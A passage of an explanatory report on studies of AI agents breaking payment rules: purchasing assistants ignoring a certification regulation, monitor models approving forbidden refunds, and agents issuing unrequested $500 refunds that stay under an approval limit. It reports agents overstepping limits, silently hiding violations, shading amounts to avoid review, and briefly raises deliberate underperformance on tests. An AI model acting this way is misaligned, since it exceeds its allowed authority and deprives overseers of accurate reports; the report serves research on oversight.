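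### Rules broken in the open

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, found that agents usually mention the rule they are breaking, even though an agent that wants to avoid review has a reason to hide what it is doing. They tested twelve models as a purchasing assistant in a company chat. The assistant's instructions told it to keep costs down and described an environmental regulation on purchases over $1,000. The strictest wording of the regulation required these purchases to come from suppliers with a particular environmental certificate.

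An employee then asked the assistant to choose one of five suppliers for toner cartridges. The cheapest charged $2,800 but had no certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and took five days longer to deliver. The researchers varied how firmly they stated the rule in the instructions and what they said there about enforcement. They ran each combination 25 times. Overall, the models chose a certified supplier between 43.5 and 89.5 percent of the time.

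Some models complied much less often when they were told about a weak penalty. When the instructions said that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no penalty, Gemini 3 Flash always complied. When they added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it complied 34 percent of the time. The certified supplier cost $2,400 more, so at a 1 in 10 chance of an audit, breaking the rule would save $2,400 for an expected fine of $240. People make the same calculation when deciding whether splitting a deposit is worth the risk. When an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200, Gemini 3 Flash again complied every time.

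According to the paper's introduction, penalty information reduced compliance in all twelve models, but compliance didn't change in five of them when this information accompanied the firm wording. When the instructions merely said that a regulation covered such purchases, the weak penalty lowered compliance in half of the models. Each setting had at most 25 answers, so small differences may be due to chance.

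Time pressure affected every model. With the neutral wording and the weak penalty, no model complied more than 9 percent of the time once the employee mentioned an urgent deadline. Also telling the models to follow the law whatever the user asked helped most of them somewhat, but only Qwen 3.5 Flash recovered fully. A fraudster who knows that an agent handles payments could easily invent a deadline, and many honest users will have real deadlines.

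Okamoto and colleagues classified 6,743 violations. In 96 percent of them, the agent mentioned the regulation in its explanation, for example by acknowledging the requirement and then recommending the cheaper supplier anyway. A manager who read the explanations would therefore discover most of the violations. In the other 4 percent, the agent cited only price, quality or delivery. The share of these silent violations ranged from 1.6 to 7.4 percent by model, and some of the most compliant models had the highest shares.

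These agents couldn't avoid the rule by splitting the purchase, because they had to pick one supplier and every offer was well above $1,000. The study shows that agents often openly disregard a rule that is expensive to follow, but it doesn't show what they would do if they could escape the rule by placing smaller orders.

### When an AI agent checks the limit

A company may also use an AI agent as the monitor. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, tested 13 small models that decide whether to carry out requests from a larger system. In the refund task, refunds above a set limit required a manager's prior approval. The other tasks involved deleting files and removing software packages.

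In each episode, the agent handled ten requests in a row, and the seventh was always forbidden. In half the episodes, the third request was ordinary. In the other half, it resembled the forbidden request, but someone with authority had lifted the restriction, so the agent was right to carry it out. An agent that judged each request separately would be equally likely to refuse the seventh in both halves.

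However, many of the models were more likely to approve the forbidden request after correctly approving the exception. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning made this mistake in 84 of 1,536 episodes after an ordinary request and in 813 after the exception. Qwen3.5-9B went from 1 to 45 of 192. Seed-OSS-36B barely changed, going from none to 4 of 1,536, which could be chance. These figures combine the refunds with the two other tasks.

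The agents seem to have mistaken forbidden requests for allowed ones. Tian and colleagues asked some of the models for a one-word verdict before each action, and most of those models judged the item allowed when they were about to act on it wrongly. When the researchers wrote each item's status next to it, at least 87 percent of the effect disappeared in every model tested. Additional training also reduced violations after an exception to almost zero in nearly all the models.

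For refunds, a company could use the simpler remedy of having ordinary software compare the amount with the limit, check whether a manager approved it, and give the agent the result. The software could just as well block any refund that breaks the rule. The agent's judgment is more useful for requests that a numerical comparison can't settle.

A monitor that sometimes makes mistakes is also vulnerable to repeated requests. In another experiment, the larger system sent the same request ten times, each time in a new session. In about three quarters of the cases, the most affected model carried it out at least once. An agent that wrongly approves a request 5 percent of the time has about a 51 percent chance of doing so at least once in 14 independent attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51). Keeping a record of refusals across sessions would make this tactic harder.

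### Breaking rules on instruction

An agent that splits payments at its user's request is the user's tool, as discussed in the previous section. In the wage experiment, six of the eight models broke a clear numerical rule for a user, with violation rates of 80 percent or more. Compliance also fell in the purchasing study when a manager had authorised the assistant to choose any vendor, reaching zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and penalty.

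Neither result concerns splitting. *FinVault*, a benchmark of attacks on financial agents published in January 2026, comes closer because it includes structuring among its 107 vulnerabilities. Attacks succeeded between 11.5 and 52.1 percent of the time in its compliance and anti-money-laundering cases, but these rates cover the whole group and don't show how often agents agreed to structure payments. The models tested date from 2025, and current ones may perform differently.

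Together, these tests indicate that some agents would likely split payments if a user asked, especially if the user gave a plausible business reason, but the tests don't show how often this would happen.

### Unrequested refunds of exactly $500

*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) contains the test that comes closest to unprompted evasion. A customer demands an immediate refund of $1,200 from a support agent that may refund at most $500 at a time. The agent should refund nothing and pass the request to someone with more authority. Six models attempted the task ten times in each of several setups.

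When the agents had direct access to every tool and no software enforced the limit, they issued a refund in 54 of 60 trials. They did much better when a coordinating agent passed the request to a support specialist with its own instructions. But in 6 of those 60 trials, the specialist issued a refund of exactly $500 that nobody had asked for. Claude Opus 4.7 did this four times and Qwen 3.5 122B twice.

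In a third setup, the researchers' own product, Skilder, controlled which tools the agents could use and blocked any refund above $500. The agents issued an unrequested $500 refund in 9 of 60 trials, seven times with Qwen 3.5 122B and twice with Ministral 3 14B. Claude Opus 4.7 never did so here, so the behaviour depends on the setup as well as the model.

Stettler and his co-authors work for the company that sells Skilder, and they tested a simulation of its controls, not the live product. These are reasons to be cautious about their comparisons with rival designs. They are weaker reasons to doubt the $500 refunds, because those were more common with Skilder than with the specialist.

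In form, these refunds are clearly shading. Without being told to, the agent reduced an amount from $1,200 to the highest that needed no approval. But a helpful human clerk might also offer an angry customer the most he was allowed to give, without wanting to hide anything from his manager.

An agent that refunds $500 avoids review only if it closes the case without referring the other $700 of the claim. The test counted any refund as a failure, even if the agent also referred the request for review, so the failure rates don't distinguish agents that avoided review from those that didn't.

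The agents could have paid the whole $1,200 in three refunds of $500, $500 and $200, because the limit applied to each refund separately. Stettler and colleagues instead describe failures in which the agents paid only part of the amount. They suggest that preventing partial refunds would take a further rule, such as requiring a record that the customer had accepted the smaller sum. A limit on the total refunded per claim would prevent agents from splitting the full amount into several refunds.

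A separate test covered how agents respond when software refuses a payment. Company policy allowed a refund only after the customer had turned down two other offers. Without enforcement, agents refunded too early in 5 to 18 of 30 trials, depending on the setup. In the two setups where software enforced the order, no early refund went through. The software blocked at least one attempt in 20 of those 60 trials, and in 14 of those 20 the agent then completed the missing steps and issued a valid refund.

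This slightly eases the worry that agents will look for a way around a refusal. But smaller refunds would not have helped the agents here, because the software checked the order of the steps, not the amount. An agent that had been refused a large payment and could try several smaller ones would have a stronger incentive to work around the refusal.

### What a direct test would look like

A small change would make the purchasing study a direct test of unprompted splitting. The assistant would choose the size of each order as well as the supplier, with no mention of splitting in its instructions. It could then buy the $2,800 of toner from the cheapest supplier in three orders of about $933, each below the $1,000 line and so outside the regulation.

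Agents might also place several orders for ordinary reasons, such as spreading out deliveries. To allow for this, researchers could compare agents' orders under two limits, here $1,000 and $5,000, as in the previous section's test of an agent's intent.

Such a test would need many more runs than most existing ones. Suppose an agent splits the order in 5 percent of runs when the line is at $5,000 and in 15 percent when it is at $1,000. Researchers would need about 140 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. With six runs per model, as in the customer service simulation, they could easily miss it.

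They would also have to record the size and timing of every order, because the three small orders would count as full compliance in a score based only on violations. A manager could also learn of the splitting from the agent's explanation, if the agent wrote that it had divided the order to avoid the certification rule. Such admissions seem quite likely at first, given how openly the agents in the purchasing study discussed the rules they broke. They could become less common if developers penalised agents for the admissions and not for the splitting itself.

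Even a well-designed test of this kind would cover only the habits a model already has, so a company that kept training an agent with its own payment system would have to repeat the test. Tests of the models themselves have a related problem, because a model might score low on purpose if a high score would bring restrictions.
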